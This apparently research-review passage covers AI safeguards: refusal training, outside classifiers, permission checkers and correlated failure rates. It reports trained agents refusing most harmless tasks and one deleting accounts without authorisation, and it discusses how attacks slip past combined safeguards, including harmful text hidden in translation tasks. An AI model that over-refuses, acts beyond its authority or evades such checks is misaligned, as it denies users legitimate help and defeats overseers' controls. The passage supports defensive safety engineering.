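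In earlier experiments, training agents to resist malicious instructions backfired. The trained agents failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without this training. In one type of attack, a trained agent deleted accounts without authorisation in 78% of attempts, while its untrained version refused. Even strong models without this training used no more authority than necessary in under 15% of requests.

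Training can make a policy more likely to stay within a spending limit that a developer writes into the prompt. Li and Zhao go too far in concluding that developers can't train action safety into a model's weights, because they assume that the input doesn't include what the model is authorized to do. A better reason to enforce the limit outside the model is that the policy might still ignore it, or an attacker might make the policy do so.

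Their argument also counts against many outside graders. A reward model or classifier that reads only the conversation has no more information about the school's budget than the policy does. Li and Zhao recommend a program that holds the list of permissions and checks each action against it before the action takes effect. The program can allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. This works well for a spending limit, but they acknowledge that nobody has a good way to specify permissions for open-ended tasks. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox hasn't said whether it may delete anything.

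A grader can sometimes infer what a user wants. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers to state the user's goal before deciding whether a prompt was harmful. The best of them had the highest average accuracy (measured by F1) of all the systems tested on five benchmarks. But disagreement among human annotators limits these graders too. On the difficult prompts the researchers chose for training, annotators agreed only moderately about harm, with a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

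### When two safeguards fail together

Since trained refusals and outside graders have different weaknesses, developers often use both. As with an ensemble of reward models, the benefit depends on how far their failures overlap:

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(grader fails when the policy has failed).

If each safeguard fails on 5% of attacks, the probability that both fail on the same attack is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p = 0.05 and ρ is the correlation between their failures.

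| Correlation between failures | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent failures) | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 (failures on exactly the same attacks) | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the failure rate, so a developer who tests each safeguard separately and multiplies the results may greatly underestimate it.

Testing the trained policy and the separate classifiers together measures how often both fail on the same attack. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of attacks got past the trained policy alone and 4.4% got past the policy and classifiers together, so the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that had beaten the policy. These results apply only to the attacks in the test, and a real attacker will look for prompts that defeat both safeguards at once.

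Reward models with the same pretraining tend to share mistakes, and a grader and policy built from the same base model may too. The classifiers in Anthropic's prototype were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Kim and colleagues recommend that a guardrail share no weights or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They admit that this is hard because models from different companies often learn from the same data.

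Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found a weakness common to both kinds of safeguard. They gave nine language models harmless tasks, such as translation, with harmful text as the material. On average, the models produced harmful output in 51% of the translation tests. Four outside safeguards also struggled to detect the harmful text, and their detection rates fell by at least 25 percentage points when the researchers made it less conspicuous. Some of these translations may be acceptable, since the user already has the text and a content moderator may need to understand it. But a developer who wants to block them can't assume that adding a standard filter will be enough.

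A grader's input may matter as much as the model it came from. Cunningham and colleagues scored attempted attacks with a probe of the policy's activations and two outside classifiers, all trained on similar data. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier. This comparison is between graders, so it doesn't show that the probe's failures are independent of the policy's. The probe would miss a dangerous answer if the policy's activations contained no sign of the danger.

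Combining safeguards can also block more harmless requests. If either of two graders can block an answer and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block between 1% and 2%. Anthropic's final system avoids most of this by having the probe refer suspicious exchanges to the classifier instead of blocking them itself. But the classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the probe lets through, so the probe's threshold for referral has to be very low. The probe refers about 5.5% of traffic, over a hundred times the share that the system finally refuses.
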